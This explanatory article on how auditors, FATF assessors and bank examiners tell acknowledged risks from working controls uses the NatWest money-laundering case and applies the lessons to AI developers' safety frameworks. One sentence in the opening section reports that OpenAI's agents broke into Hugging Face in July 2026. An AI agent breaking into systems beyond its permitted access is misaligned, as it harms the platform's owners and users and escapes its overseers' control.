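# What evidence shows that an AI developer has changed its risk controls

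## The difference between acknowledging a risk and changing a control

A risk control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits a harm. A filter that stops an AI model from helping with a chemical weapon is a control, and so is a rule that two people must approve a large bank transfer. An acknowledgement is a statement that a risk exists or matters, and organisations make them in policies, annual reports and testimony to legislatures. An acknowledgement can be sincere and accurate even if no control changes, so a regulator who wants to know whether a company has reduced a risk needs other evidence. Auditors and bank supervisors have worked for decades on what that evidence should be.

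Much of their experience comes from the fight against money laundering, in which criminals disguise the proceeds of crime as lawful income. A drug dealer cannot easily buy a house with cash, but money in a company's bank account looks like income from trade. Governments therefore require banks to identify their customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicions to the authorities. Bankers call these duties anti-money-laundering, or AML. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international standards. Its assessors grade each country's laws separately from the results those laws produce.

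Regulators now face the same problem of proof with frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose models. This problem became harder to put off after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A safeguard is a control that a developer applies to a model or to the systems it runs on. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do at each level of capability. A framework is mostly a set of promises, and a company can publish one before it has built the safeguards it describes. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in nuclear power and offshore oil wrote safety cases long before AI developers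 did. A safety case should come closer to proof than a framework does, but how close depends on the evidence it contains.

### Five stages, followed through one bank

Suppose a bank's managers know that criminals launder money through cash deposits, and say so (acknowledgement). They then write a rule that an investigator must look at any business paying in far more cash than it forecast (design). They load the rule into the software that watches accounts (implementation), staff investigate the alerts month after month and act on what they find (operation), and in the end less criminal cash comes in (outcome). Any of these steps can fail. Several did at National Westminster Bank (NatWest), a large British bank, and the judge who sentenced it described the failures in detail in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021).

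They concerned one customer, a gold dealer called Fowler Oldfield, which opened an account in 2011. The dealer expected sales of about £15 million a year, and the bank understood that it would handle no cash for the business. Over the next five years Fowler Oldfield deposited about £365 million, including about £264 million in cash. At the peak it deposited up to £1.8 million a day.

NatWest had acknowledged the risk. Its parent group's policy classed businesses with a high cash turnover as potentially high risk and gave "cash for gold" operations as the example. The policy proves that someone at the bank had thought about this type of customer, but it doesn't show whether anyone was watching them. The bank refused the account at first, then accepted it on condition that the relationship manager, the employee who looked after the customer, carry out an extra review after six months, but no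 document shows whether he did.

Design evidence shows that a control would reduce the risk if it ran as described. For the cash rule, this means the written procedure and its thresholds and, better still, a trial on old accounts to see whether the rule would have caught known launderers. Cockerill recorded that the overall design of NatWest's monitoring followed industry guidance, although its policies didn't warn against relying too heavily on relationship managers when judging a suspicious account. But a written procedure cannot show whether the software in use contains the rule.

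To confirm that a control has changed, a supervisor needs implementation evidence, which is proof that the control exists and is switched on where the risk arises. An examiner could inspect the live settings, or send a test deposit through each route by which cash enters the bank. Such a test would have exposed the worst fault in the NatWest case. The bank's monitoring software treated cash that arrived through its cash centres as cheques, so the rules for cash never applied to it. The rules for cheques were less strict, and for most of the bank's relationship with the customer, Fowler Oldfield, none were specific to cheques. The bank also switched rules off at times, in some cases because they produced too many alerts. The Independent reported that the court heard the error lasted from 2008 to March 2017 and affected around £165 million of Fowler Oldfield's payments. The gap affected the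 monitoring of many customers who deposited cash, not only Fowler Oldfield, according to *NatWest fined £264.8 million for anti-money laundering failures*, an announcement by the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator that prosecuted the bank.

The error is a failure of coverage, the share of the relevant activity to which a control applies. An examiner who tested one deposit at one branch counter might have seen the software handle it correctly and concluded that the control worked. A second control stopped applying to Fowler Oldfield in December 2013, when its risk rating fell from high to low. This was apparently a by-product of a programme to improve the bank's customer data and ratings, though NatWest was never able to explain exactly how it happened.

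Some of the monitoring did raise alarms. Between November 2013 and June 2016, staff filed 11 internal reports about Fowler Oldfield and the software raised 10 alerts. Employees at one cash centre noticed that the notes smelled musty, as if from long storage, and set up their own team to watch the deposits. The failure was in the investigations that followed, and only operating evidence, meaning proof that a control worked as designed over a stated period, would have revealed it. Cockerill counted 19 investigations between the change in the account's activity in late 2013 and a review in March 2016. None of the 19 records showed the investigator assessing whether the customer's explanation for the new cash was credible. Many of the investigators worked in a new office with inexperienced staff and an emphasis on closing alerts within 30 days. They also lacked access to the relationship manager's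 records. Each alert they closed made later ones less likely, because the software learned from the result.

A supervisor who asked only for the number of alerts and the share closed on time could have received reassuring figures. Reading a sample of the case files would have given the supervisor cause for concern. The bank did not file a suspicious activity report about Fowler Oldfield itself until it learned of the police investigation.

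Outcome evidence shows that the harm, or a good measure of it, has fallen. It is what the public cares about and usually the hardest evidence to get. Nobody can count laundered cash directly, so a bank has to use indirect measures, such as confirmed cases or unexplained deposits by risky customers, and these can mislead. A fall in cash alerts may mean that criminals have given up, or that the software has started to record cash as cheques. Launderers may also have moved to another bank, which improves the first bank's figures without stopping the crime. Anyone who wants to credit the control with the improvement therefore needs operating evidence as well.

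Spending is not one of the five stages. NatWest's parent group authorised £700 million for its AML systems, processes and controls between 2010 and 2015, when most of these events happened.

### Design and operation in an audit

Financial auditors distinguish between whether a control is designed to work and whether it has worked in practice. The main American text is *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of controls over financial reporting. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of listed companies. To test design, the auditor asks whether the control would prevent or detect a serious error if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor checks whether the control actually runs that way.

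Public-sector auditors distinguish between implementing a control and operating it. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada considers a control implemented if it functions in one instance, which shows that it is present at one point in time. The US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, updated in 2025 for federal managers, require more evidence for operation. The evaluator looks at whether people applied the control at the relevant times, how consistently, by whom or by what means, and whether they applied it as designed. If an organisation used substantially different controls at different times in the period, the evaluator judges each separately. This rule would apply to an AI developer that replaces its filters with every new model, because a year of good results from the old filter would not show that the new one operates effectively.

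The PCAOB ranks the ways auditors can test a control, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again themselves. Asking staff is never enough on its own. Testing over a longer period provides more evidence, and a new control must have run long enough for the auditor to test it. Auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

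A control can pass with some deviations, and GAO expects "reasonable, not absolute, assurance" even from a good system, since people make mistakes, collude or override the rules. One failure therefore does not prove a control worthless. The PCAOB grades a weakness by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the control will miss an error and by how large the error could be, whether or not one has occurred. By that standard, an AI developer cannot show that a weak safeguard is adequate by pointing out that nothing bad has happened.

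The same distinction appears in SOC 2 reports, in which independent accountants assess how companies that process other people's data control security and related matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers a single date, and a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). Suppose a company has a rule that employees lose access to its systems when they leave. For a Type 1 report, the accountant examines the rule and the process behind it on, say, 30 June, to judge whether the design is suitable. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also samples people who left during the period and checks in the ticketing system that somebody revoked their access, a test the Cloud Security Alliance gives as an example. If three of 25 leavers could still log in a month later, the accountant would have to record those exceptions in the Type 2 report,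 even though the Type 1 report could contain none.

Even the Type 2 report has limits that matter for AI. The examination starts from the company's own description of its system. The accountant gives an opinion on whether that description is fair, as the Journal of Accountancy sets out, but does not test a research cluster outside the agreed scope. The report can also show that a control operated, such as the removal of former employees' access, but not that fewer intruders got in as a result.

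### Why a firm may stop at acknowledgement

Controlling a risk takes much more money and time than acknowledging it. A bank has to pay someone to investigate every alert, which helps explain why someone switches off a rule that raises too many. Competition also discourages AI developers from strengthening their controls. If a developer holds back a model for two months to strengthen a safeguard and its rivals don't, it bears the whole delay, while most of the benefit of a safer model goes to other people.

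Legal protection is a less obvious motive. In many fields, American law reduces or removes a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme, such as a code of conduct, staff training or a complaints procedure. Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that this encourages imitation, because the outward signs of a good programme are easy to copy and courts and regulators have trouble judging its real effect, especially after the fact. A firm can thus gain legal protection and a respectable appearance without changing its conduct. It may want to do so because low penalties or patchy detection make the violation profitable, or because its managers benefit from misconduct and bear few of the losses. Krawiec found the evidence on whether such programmes reduce misconduct thin and mixed, with many of the better studies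 showing no effect. Her review covered ethics codes, programmes of the kind that the federal sentencing guidelines recommend, and diversity training, so it is a reason to distrust programmes that exist only on paper, but it has little bearing on whether a software filter works.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman reached a similar view by studying how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. According to the summary in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), Edelman argued that when a law is ambiguous, constrains firms' procedures and is weakly enforced, firms must work out what compliance means. They respond by creating offices and procedures, and the ones that survive legal challenge spread to other firms. Researchers call such measures symbolic when they signal attention to the law but change little in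 practice. A typical example is an anti-discrimination office with no authority over hiring.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of a policy or grievance procedure that an employer had not discriminated. In a follow-up, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on such structures without examining whether they were adequate. The direction of causation is somewhat uncertain, since a judge who already favours the employer may cite its policy manual as a reason. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to side with employees. Officials who support a law's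 aims can evidently still mistake the existence of a policy for evidence that it works, and an AI regulator could make the same mistake with a developer's published safety framework.

Acknowledging a risk has some value, and firms that stop there are not usually acting in bad faith. Krawiec thought most managers were sincere. Cockerill accepted that NatWest had been trying to improve, and nobody suggested that it had deliberately broken the rules; the bank even made a small loss on Fowler Oldfield. Acknowledgement is also a necessary first step, because someone has to identify a risk before anyone can design a control for it. In her book *Working Law*, Edelman granted that anti-discrimination policies are some progress.

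An acknowledgement can also bind the firm that makes it. NatWest's policies required it to review every high-risk customer at least once a year, and again after events such as the arrival of a new director. Cockerill measured the bank against those commitments and listed the reviews it had missed. British law also required the bank to be able to show its supervisor that its monitoring matched the risk, so being unable to show this was itself a breach. Krieger and colleagues cite similar evidence from employment research that agreements with tangible goals, for which the employer had to answer to a federal agency, increased the number of women and minority managers, whereas diversity training and networking programmes did little.

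How firmly a statement binds a firm depends on its wording and on whether anyone outside will hold the firm to it. A commitment to an annual review is firm in its wording because it is clear whether the review took place. NatWest's group policy on automated monitoring was much looser. It required closer monitoring of riskier customers only "where the capability to do so exists". In 2011 the accountancy firm KPMG told the bank that its software monitored high-risk customers no differently from the rest. The bank introduced its first rules specific to high-risk customers in March 2016, three months before the police told it about Fowler Oldfield.

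## How FATF grades a country's laws and its results separately

FATF's assessors give every country two sets of grades. The grades for technical compliance cover the laws, powers and institutions that a country has in place, and the grades for effectiveness cover what it achieves with them. The assessors grade the two separately because a country can pass a good money laundering law and set up a supervisor while its banks go on accepting criminal cash. British law required NatWest to monitor its customers throughout the years in which it took Fowler Oldfield's cash, but reading the statutes would not have revealed the fault in the bank's software.

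FATF calls its reviews mutual evaluations because governments review one another. FATF and nine regional bodies evaluate the 205 countries and territories in their network, according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026). Evaluations used to focus mainly on laws. FATF's introduction to the process, *Mutual Evaluations*, says the organisation learned from experience that "having the laws in the books is not enough". Assessing effectiveness is now the larger part of the work.

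### Forty Recommendations and eleven outcomes

FATF's standards consist of 40 Recommendations. Recommendations 1 and 2 cover how a government assesses its risks and coordinates its agencies, 3 and 4 cover the crime of money laundering and the confiscation of its proceeds, and 5 to 8 cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. Recommendations 9 to 23 set out the preventive measures that countries must impose on businesses, such as checking customers' identities, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions. Recommendations 24 and 25 cover finding out who really owns a company or trust, 26 to 35 cover the powers and duties of supervisors, police and other authorities, and 36 to 40 cover cooperation between countries.

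Assessors work from the *Methodology*, a manual that FATF (2022) adopted for its current, fifth round of evaluations. It divides each Recommendation into numbered criteria. Assessors grade a country compliant with a Recommendation if they find no shortcomings, largely compliant if the shortcomings are minor, partially compliant if they are moderate and non-compliant if they are major. One serious gap can be enough for the lowest grade, so assessors don't simply count the criteria a country meets.

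At this stage, assessors look for a legal requirement. Under one criterion of Recommendation 1, they check whether the law requires banks to adopt controls approved by senior managers, monitor how well they work and take stronger measures where the risk is higher. A country can satisfy the criterion by enacting this duty, even if half its banks ignore it. For penalties, technical compliance depends on whether the law offers a sufficient range of sanctions, while effectiveness depends on which sanctions supervisors and courts have imposed and whether these make offenders comply and deter others.

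FATF assessors may mention a draft law in their report, but only measures in force by the end of their visit can affect the ratings for technical compliance or effectiveness. A voluntary industry code that nobody can enforce does not count towards technical compliance, though assessors may consider it when rating effectiveness if it helps in practice. An AI regulator that followed the same two rules would give a developer no credit for a safeguard it plans to build, and would credit a voluntary safety framework only for what the developer had done under it.

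FATF grades effectiveness on eleven Immediate Outcomes, each a result that a country with a working system should achieve. The table gives them in shortened form, with the grades that FATF (2026) lists for Malaysia's December 2025 evaluation, one of the first under the new round.

| Immediate Outcome | Malaysia's grade |
|---|---|
| 1. Authorities understand the country's risks and coordinate action against them | Substantial |
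| 2. Authorities exchange information and evidence with other countries | Moderate |
| 3. Supervisors oversee financial and virtual-asset firms, and the firms apply preventive measures and report suspicions | Substantial |
| 4. The same for exposed businesses outside finance | Moderate |
| 5. Criminals cannot misuse companies and trusts, and authorities can find out who owns them | Moderate |
| 6. Authorities use financial intelligence in investigations | Substantial |
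| 7. Authorities investigate money laundering and prosecute and punish offenders | Moderate |
| 8. Authorities confiscate the proceeds of crime | Moderate |
| 9. Authorities investigate terrorist financing and prosecute and punish those behind it | Substantial |
| 10. Terrorists cannot raise, move or use funds | Substantial |
| 11. People involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction cannot raise, move or use funds | Substantial |

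Outcome 4 covers businesses such as casinos, estate agents, lawyers and dealers in precious metals, so it would apply to the conduct of a gold dealer like Fowler Oldfield. NatWest's conduct would fall under Outcome 3.

The scale for outcomes also has four grades of effectiveness. High means that the country achieves the outcome to a very large extent and needs only minor improvements. Substantial means that it does so to a large extent and needs moderate improvements. Moderate is worse than it sounds, because it means that the country achieves the outcome only "to some extent" and needs major improvements. Low means that it achieves the outcome hardly or not at all. Assessors normally attach the short list of actions a country must take first to outcomes graded moderate or low, so FATF evidently regards a moderate grade as a problem to fix.

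Malaysia was compliant or largely compliant with all 40 Recommendations, the only country of the first seven in the new round to be so, but it reached a substantial grade on only six of the eleven outcomes. The difference is clearest in Outcome 4, which covers businesses outside finance. Three Recommendations deal directly with these businesses, covering their checks on customers, their other preventive duties and their supervision. Malaysia was compliant with one and largely compliant with the other two, so its laws in this area had at most minor shortcomings. But FATF judged that what supervisors and businesses did under those laws needed major improvements. Malaysia's laws on banks were about equally good, and FATF graded the results there as substantial.

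### From the desk review to the published grades

A full evaluation takes up to 18 months. FATF decides the order in which it evaluates countries based on the time since the last evaluation, the level of risk, and the size of the economy and financial sector, under its fifth-round procedures (FATF, 2022). Its president appoints the assessors from a pool of trained national experts, and the country has no say in who is chosen.

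The assessors start with the law. The country sends them its statutes, regulations and other legal instruments, and they check these against the criteria, which takes about four months, or longer if they need translations. They then draft a report with a technical grade for every Recommendation, all before they visit the country.

The assessors then decide where to concentrate, which FATF calls scoping. They have to grade all eleven outcomes but may examine some in much less detail than others. FATF tells them to consider which types of crime generate money in the country, how much of the economy runs on cash and how much money crosses the border. They also have to classify each industry as highly, moderately or less important. If casinos handle large sums from abroad while insurers sell little except motor policies, the assessors will spend more time on the casinos, and weak controls there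 will lower the grade more than weak controls at the insurers.

Assessors use the government's national risk assessment as a starting point for scoping the evaluation, but FATF doesn't let them accept it uncritically. They review how the government produced it, whether its conclusions follow from the analysis, and whether other credible sources differ. If they can't agree with the authorities about the main risks, they explain the disagreement in the report and proceed on their own understanding. Without this rule, a country could get an easy evaluation by overlooking its worst problem. An AI developer could do the same by leaving a dangerous capability out of its risk assessment.

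The assessors visit the country mainly to judge effectiveness. They ask for evidence that the measures are working, and the country supplies it before, during and after the visit. The assessors then finish the draft, which now contains both sets of grades. The country comments on the draft and meets the assessors face to face, and independent reviewers also read it, but the assessors alone decide the wording and the grades they propose.

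The assessors' proposal goes to the plenary, the meeting of all members that FATF holds three times a year. Overruling the assessors takes a consensus of the members, and the country under evaluation has no vote. A single member that sides with the assessors can therefore block a change, which protects grades from lobbying but also preserves mistaken ones. After the plenary, countries across FATF's network check the report for quality and consistency, and publication usually follows about two months later. The February 2026 plenary adopted the reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore (FATF, 2026), and they were published in April and May. Canada and Türkiye went through the same stage at the June plenary (FATF, 2026). Once its report is published, a country has three years to carry out the most important recommendations.

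### The burden of proof

In a mutual evaluation, the country is responsible for demonstrating that its system is effective, under paragraph 48 of the *Methodology*. If the country doesn't make the evidence available, FATF writes, "assessors can only conclude that the system is not effective". For technical compliance, the country similarly has to demonstrate that its system meets the Recommendations. FATF last amended the text in June 2026, and its summary of the current version, *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, still requires each country to demonstrate that it has an effective framework.

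The practical reason for this rule is that the government holds the inspection reports, case files and penalty records, while the assessors are visiting from abroad. If the assessors had to prove failure, a government could protect its grade by keeping poor records or answering slowly. Under paragraph 48, both count against it. If a supervisor says that it inspected 200 estate agents last year and made them correct the problems it found, but cannot produce the inspection reports, the assessors have no evidence that the inspections achieved anything. They therefore cannot count the inspections in the country's favour, and they don't need to show that the inspections never happened.

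A country may exempt a type of business from some of the rules if the risk is low, but here too it has to provide the evidence and analysis behind its decision, and FATF requires a "proven low risk". A government's statement that nobody had reported any laundering through such businesses would not be enough. A developer that declines to apply a safeguard because it judges a model harmless is making the same sort of claim, and a regulator could demand the same sort of proof.

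The rule makes the grades less accurate. A low grade may mean that criminals launder money freely or that officials did competent work but documented it badly, and the ratings table shows the same grade in both cases. Poor documentation is more likely to lower the grade of a small, poor country with few staff to compile records than that of a rich one. To address this, FATF requires assessors to explain in the written report which information they considered most significant, how they interpreted the data and which deficiencies they hold responsible for a weak result. Readers need that report to tell whether a low grade reflects poor results or poor documentation.

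The country has to produce the evidence, but assessors don't simply accept it. FATF wants them to review the country's views critically and to use other credible sources, preferably several, when they judge the context in which its system operates.

### What counts as evidence of effectiveness

For each outcome, the *Methodology* starts with a benchmark, which is a short description of a country that achieves the outcome. It then sets out the core issues, which are questions that assessors must answer about every country, in more or less depth depending on the risk. Next, it gives examples of information that could help to answer the questions, including particular statistics. None of these examples is compulsory, since countries keep very different records. Finally, it lists specific factors, which are the activities, processes and resources that normally help to produce the outcome.

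Assessors use the factors to find out why a country's results are weak. If lawyers hardly ever report suspicious clients, for example, the supervisor may have too few inspectors, or nobody may have told the lawyers what a suspicious transaction looks like. If the country is plainly doing well, assessors can skip most of this analysis and briefly explain what works. FATF asks them to concentrate on the quality of the factors and to treat the core issues as aids to understanding, never as a checklist, so the existence of a process does not count for much by itself. FATF also advises against basing a conclusion on the number of deficiencies, since a country may have several trivial ones, or strengths elsewhere that make up for them.

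Some outcomes require every step in a series to succeed. To achieve Outcome 7, a country has to investigate money laundering, prosecute the people responsible and punish them. If prosecutors drop every case, the country's grade will be low however good its investigations are. NatWest's monitoring failed in the same way, at the investigation stage.

Statistics are useful, but FATF warns that assessing effectiveness "is not a statistical exercise". One reason is that the same figure can support opposite conclusions. If suspicious transaction reports double, banks may have become more alert, more criminals may be using the banks, or compliance officers may now be reporting everything unusual to protect themselves. To find out which, an assessor would want to read some of the reports and ask the police what they did with them. FATF asks for particular caution in comparing countries, and such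 comparisons are often worthless because laws, crime and methods of counting differ.

FATF adds that high outputs do not always help achieve the outcome. If banks send the authorities many poor reports, analysts have less time for the good ones. Police forces and prosecutors can also raise their totals by choosing easy cases. FATF says it designed the fifth round to make countries and assessors concentrate on the areas of highest risk, not just those where it is easier to open investigations and win convictions. A country could convict 300 people of laundering the proceeds of petty theft and still have a serious problem if large sums from foreign corruption pass through its property market.

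AI developers also publish figures that are outputs in FATF's sense, such as the number of accounts they have banned or harmful requests they have blocked. These figures are evidence that a safeguard is doing something, but a regulator would need to know how many harmful requests got through, and how dangerous they were, before concluding that it was working.

### The gap between understanding a risk and controlling it

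Outcome 1 is the closest to acknowledgement, but it requires authorities to coordinate action as well as understand the risk. Outcomes 3 and 4 cover whether supervisors and businesses act on the risk. FATF accepts that a poor understanding of risk can damage the other outcomes, because supervisors then send their inspectors to the wrong places. It still grades the outcomes separately, so readers can see how often countries understand a risk without controlling it.

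The largest body of evidence is the fourth round of reports, published between 2014 and 2026. In that round, Outcome 3 covered supervision and Outcome 4 covered the measures that banks and other businesses take to prevent laundering. In an alphabetical table that FATF (2025) compiled in January 2025, 37 of the 118 countries from Albania to Nepal had a substantial or high grade for understanding their risks, but only four had one for preventive measures. All but one of those 37 had a moderate or low grade for preventive measures.

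Outcome 1 was graded higher than Outcome 3 in 47 of the 118 countries, higher than Outcome 4 in 48, and higher than both in 39. It was graded lower than Outcome 3 in only eight countries, and lower than Outcome 4 in only eight. These counts probably understate the gap, because another 33 countries had the lowest grade on Outcome 1 and could not score lower on any other outcome. France shows the same pattern, although its system is strong. Its 2022 grades were substantial or high for every outcome except 3 and 4.

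Some of this difference may come from the evidence each outcome requires. A finance ministry can write a good national risk assessment with a small team and give the assessors a copy. To earn a good grade for preventive measures, a country has to show that thousands of private firms check their customers properly. The country bears the burden of proof, so every gap in that evidence counts against it. The two outcomes are also judged against different benchmarks, so a "substantial" grade for understanding risk and a "moderate" grade for prevention are not directly comparable. But differences in record-keeping probably don't explain all of a gap of 48 countries to eight.

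Laws have improved much faster than this. NGM's *About the FATF* quotes FATF's annual report, which puts technical compliance above 75% "in all major areas of FATF's work". Comparing such figures with the effectiveness grades requires care, because the two can be years apart. In the fourth round, follow-up reports changed a country's technical grades but carried over the effectiveness grades from the original evaluation. In 2018 Mauritius was compliant or largely compliant with fewer than half of the Recommendations, and by January 2023 with all 40. Its table entry for 2023 still contains the effectiveness grades from 2018, seven of them low. The grades therefore don't show whether practice in Mauritius improved a great deal or hardly at all in those years.

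The fifth round allows a cleaner comparison because both sets of grades come from the same new evaluation. FATF's table covered seven countries by late May 2026.

| Country | Recommendations compliant or largely compliant (of 40) | Outcomes substantial or high (of 11) | Outcome 1 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 39 | 3 | Moderate | Substantial | Moderate |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
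| Italy | 36 | 8 | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 | High | Substantial | Moderate |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 | Substantial | Substantial | Moderate |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial |

Together, the seven countries were rated compliant or largely compliant in 261 of 280 technical grades (93%) and substantial or high in 43 of 77 effectiveness grades (56%). None received a low effectiveness grade. Austria and Latvia were each compliant or largely compliant with 39 of the 40 Recommendations, but Latvia was rated substantial or high on ten of the 11 outcomes and Austria on three.

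FATF considers a country with bad laws unlikely to have an effective system, because supervisors and police need legal powers, but it doesn't assume that good laws will produce one. Belgium had both the weakest technical grades and the weakest results of the seven countries, which fits this expectation, but seven countries are far too few to test it. FATF allows for exceptions, for instance where a country faces little risk or uses measures that the standards don't require, but assessors must justify in detail any exception they report.

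Understanding of risk was ahead of the controls on financial firms only in Latvia, and behind them in Austria. It was ahead of the controls on businesses outside finance in Italy, Latvia, Malaysia and Serbia. FATF redefined Outcomes 3 and 4 after the fourth round, so these results don't show that banks have caught up since then. Outcome 3 used to cover supervisors, and Outcome 4 covered businesses of every kind. Outcome 3 now covers both supervisors and businesses in finance and virtual assets, and Outcome 4 covers both in all other sectors.

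That change removes a way for a country to earn credit for activity alone. Under the old scheme, a supervisor could in principle get a good grade for well-planned inspections even if the banks it inspected had not improved. Assessors now give a single grade that covers both the inspections and the banks' behaviour. The drawback is that readers can no longer tell from a moderate grade whether the supervisor or the banks are at fault, and have to check the report.

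### Two objections from academics

Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, who have studied the evaluations, object that the underlying data are weak and that too much depends on the assessors' judgement. FATF largely concedes the second point, describing the process as "reliant on the judgement of assessors", who weigh the core issues differently from one country to the next. It applies one standard to every country and wants the grades to be comparable, but it warns assessors to be very careful with data from other countries. The consistency of the grades depends on the written benchmarks and on the independent reviewers and plenary members, who have read many reports.

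The reviewers can notice that one team was harsher on a country than another team was on a similar one, but they have no count of laundered money to check a grade against. If every team were too impressed by thick files of inspection reports, the reviewers would probably make the same mistake. This is a reason to treat a one-grade difference between two countries as uncertain, but it doesn't seem enough to explain a pattern as lopsided as the one between Outcomes 1 and 4, unless assessors worldwide are biased in the same direction.

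Ronald Pol's more basic objection is that many of FATF's "outcomes" are really activities, and the wording of the list supports him. Authorities can investigate, prosecute and confiscate, and supervisors can supervise, without any fall in money laundering. Outcomes 5, 10 and 11 are closer to results because they require that criminals or terrorists cannot do something, but assessors still have to infer whether that is true from what officials and businesses do. FATF doesn't expect assessors to directly evaluate its highest objective, which is to protect the financial system and the wider economy from these threats. In the terms used for the bank, a technical compliance grade rests on design evidence and some implementation evidence, while an effectiveness grade rests mostly on operating evidence. FATF collects little outcome evidence in the strict sense.

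A defender of FATF could argue that such evidence cannot be obtained, and that a country that investigates its worst launderers and confiscates their money is more likely to be reducing the harm than one that does neither. This argument holds only if the country focuses on its main risks, which FATF's changes for the fifth round are mostly meant to ensure. Assessors must concentrate on the highest risks, and countries receive a small number of actions to complete within three years, which FATF wants assessors to make measurable and "outcome oriented". Convictions for petty theft should therefore no longer make up for inaction on corruption. But the reforms add no new source of data on laundered money, so they only partly answer Pol's objection and leave the complaint about weak data largely unresolved.

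FATF has also shortened its assessment rounds, from ten years on average to an expected six. In April 2015, Belgium received a grade of "substantial" for understanding its risks. That grade remained in the ratings until the report of December 2025, when assessors lowered it to "moderate". Some of the fall may reflect the stricter method.

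## How a bank's anti-money-laundering controls are tested

FATF's assessors grade whole countries and see little of what happens inside any one bank. Bank examiners, who work for national supervisors, can look at a bank's software, settings and case files, so they can ask for more exact proof. For example, they examine transaction monitoring, in which a bank searches its customers' payments for signs of crime and has to pick out a few bad cases from millions of innocent ones. An AI developer has much the same task when it looks for dangerous requests among ordinary ones.

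Banks in the United States monitor transactions to meet their reporting duty under the Bank Secrecy Act, the country's main AML law. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions totalling $5,000 or more involve criminal money, evade the Act's reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that also enforces the Act. Bank examiners use a common manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of the federal banking regulators.

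### From risk assessment to suspicious activity report

Suppose a car repair shop tells its bank to expect $40,000 a month, mostly in card payments. A year later, it starts receiving dozens of small transfers a day through a payment app and sends most of the money abroad within hours. An examiner can check whether the bank would notice by tracing the route such payments take. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* suggests first mapping the bank's process, then following an alert from start to finish. Auditors call this a walkthrough. It shows how the parts of the process connect and who is responsible for each, but following one alert doesn't show how reliably the process works.

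The process starts with the bank's risk assessment, in which staff rate each product, type of customer and country. FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning* tells examiners to plan their work around this assessment, earlier audits and examinations, and the status of the problems these found. For the repair shop, an examiner would ask how the bank rated payment-app transfers, what analysis supported the rating, and when and why anyone changed it. A high rating should lead to a rule or some other control.

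A monitoring rule can only catch payments that reach it. Banks label each transaction with a code, which determines the rules the monitoring software applies. If payment-app transfers have no code of their own, or are lost on the way from the payment system, the software will not check them properly. The examiner therefore asks for the data lineage, a record of every system the data pass through and what each one does to them. A complete list of products and channels should show which rules apply to each. The examiner can also check whether the number and value of payments that left the payment systems on a given day match those that arrived in the monitoring software.

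The rules, which bankers call scenarios, have thresholds, such as $10,000 received within five days. Adjusting these thresholds is called tuning. An examiner wants to know who set each threshold, what data they used, who approved later changes, and which rules are switched off and for how long.

When a payment pattern crosses a threshold, the bank's software raises an alert, and an employee has to review it. The age of the backlog matters more than its size. A queue of 500 alerts from this week may be normal, but if they date from last spring, suspicious customers have had months to carry on. The FFIEC has long told examiners to judge a monitoring system against the bank's risks, transaction volume and staffing. If alerts have doubled and the number of investigators hasn't changed, the examiner should ask how the investigators are keeping up.

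The examiner then reads a sample of closed alerts. The repair shop's file should show that the investigator compared the transfers with the business the shop had described and had a reason for accepting or rejecting its explanation. NatWest's 19 investigations of Fowler Oldfield would have failed this check. If the investigator found the activity suspicious, the bank generally has 30 days from first detecting the relevant facts to file its report. The examiner can check whether the bank met that deadline and whether the police could use the report.

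The FFIEC describes five interdependent parts of a monitoring system, from spotting unusual activity to watching for more of it after the bank files a report. It warns that a breakdown in any of them can damage the reporting. The FDIC (2024), the regulator that insures bank deposits, has published manual text that also requires the bank's practices to match its written policies.

### Testing the rules themselves

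Reperformance is the strongest kind of test in the PCAOB's ranking. To reperform a monitoring rule, the tester applies it to a month of payments using separate software and compares the resulting alerts with the bank's. The payments have to come from the original payment systems. If the tester copies them from the monitoring software, any product missing from that software will also be missing from the test, and the two lists of alerts will match despite the gap.

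Testers can also simulate suspicious activity. In a seeded test, staff write down which alert they expect, then send made-up payments through the system in a pattern that should trigger a particular rule. The main advantage is that the tester knows the right answer. Seeded tests are also the most direct check on coverage if staff send a payment through every channel. But banks often run them in a copy of the system, where the codes and settings may differ from the live ones. Each seeded payment also tests only one route on one day, and investigators who know that a test is under way may work more carefully.

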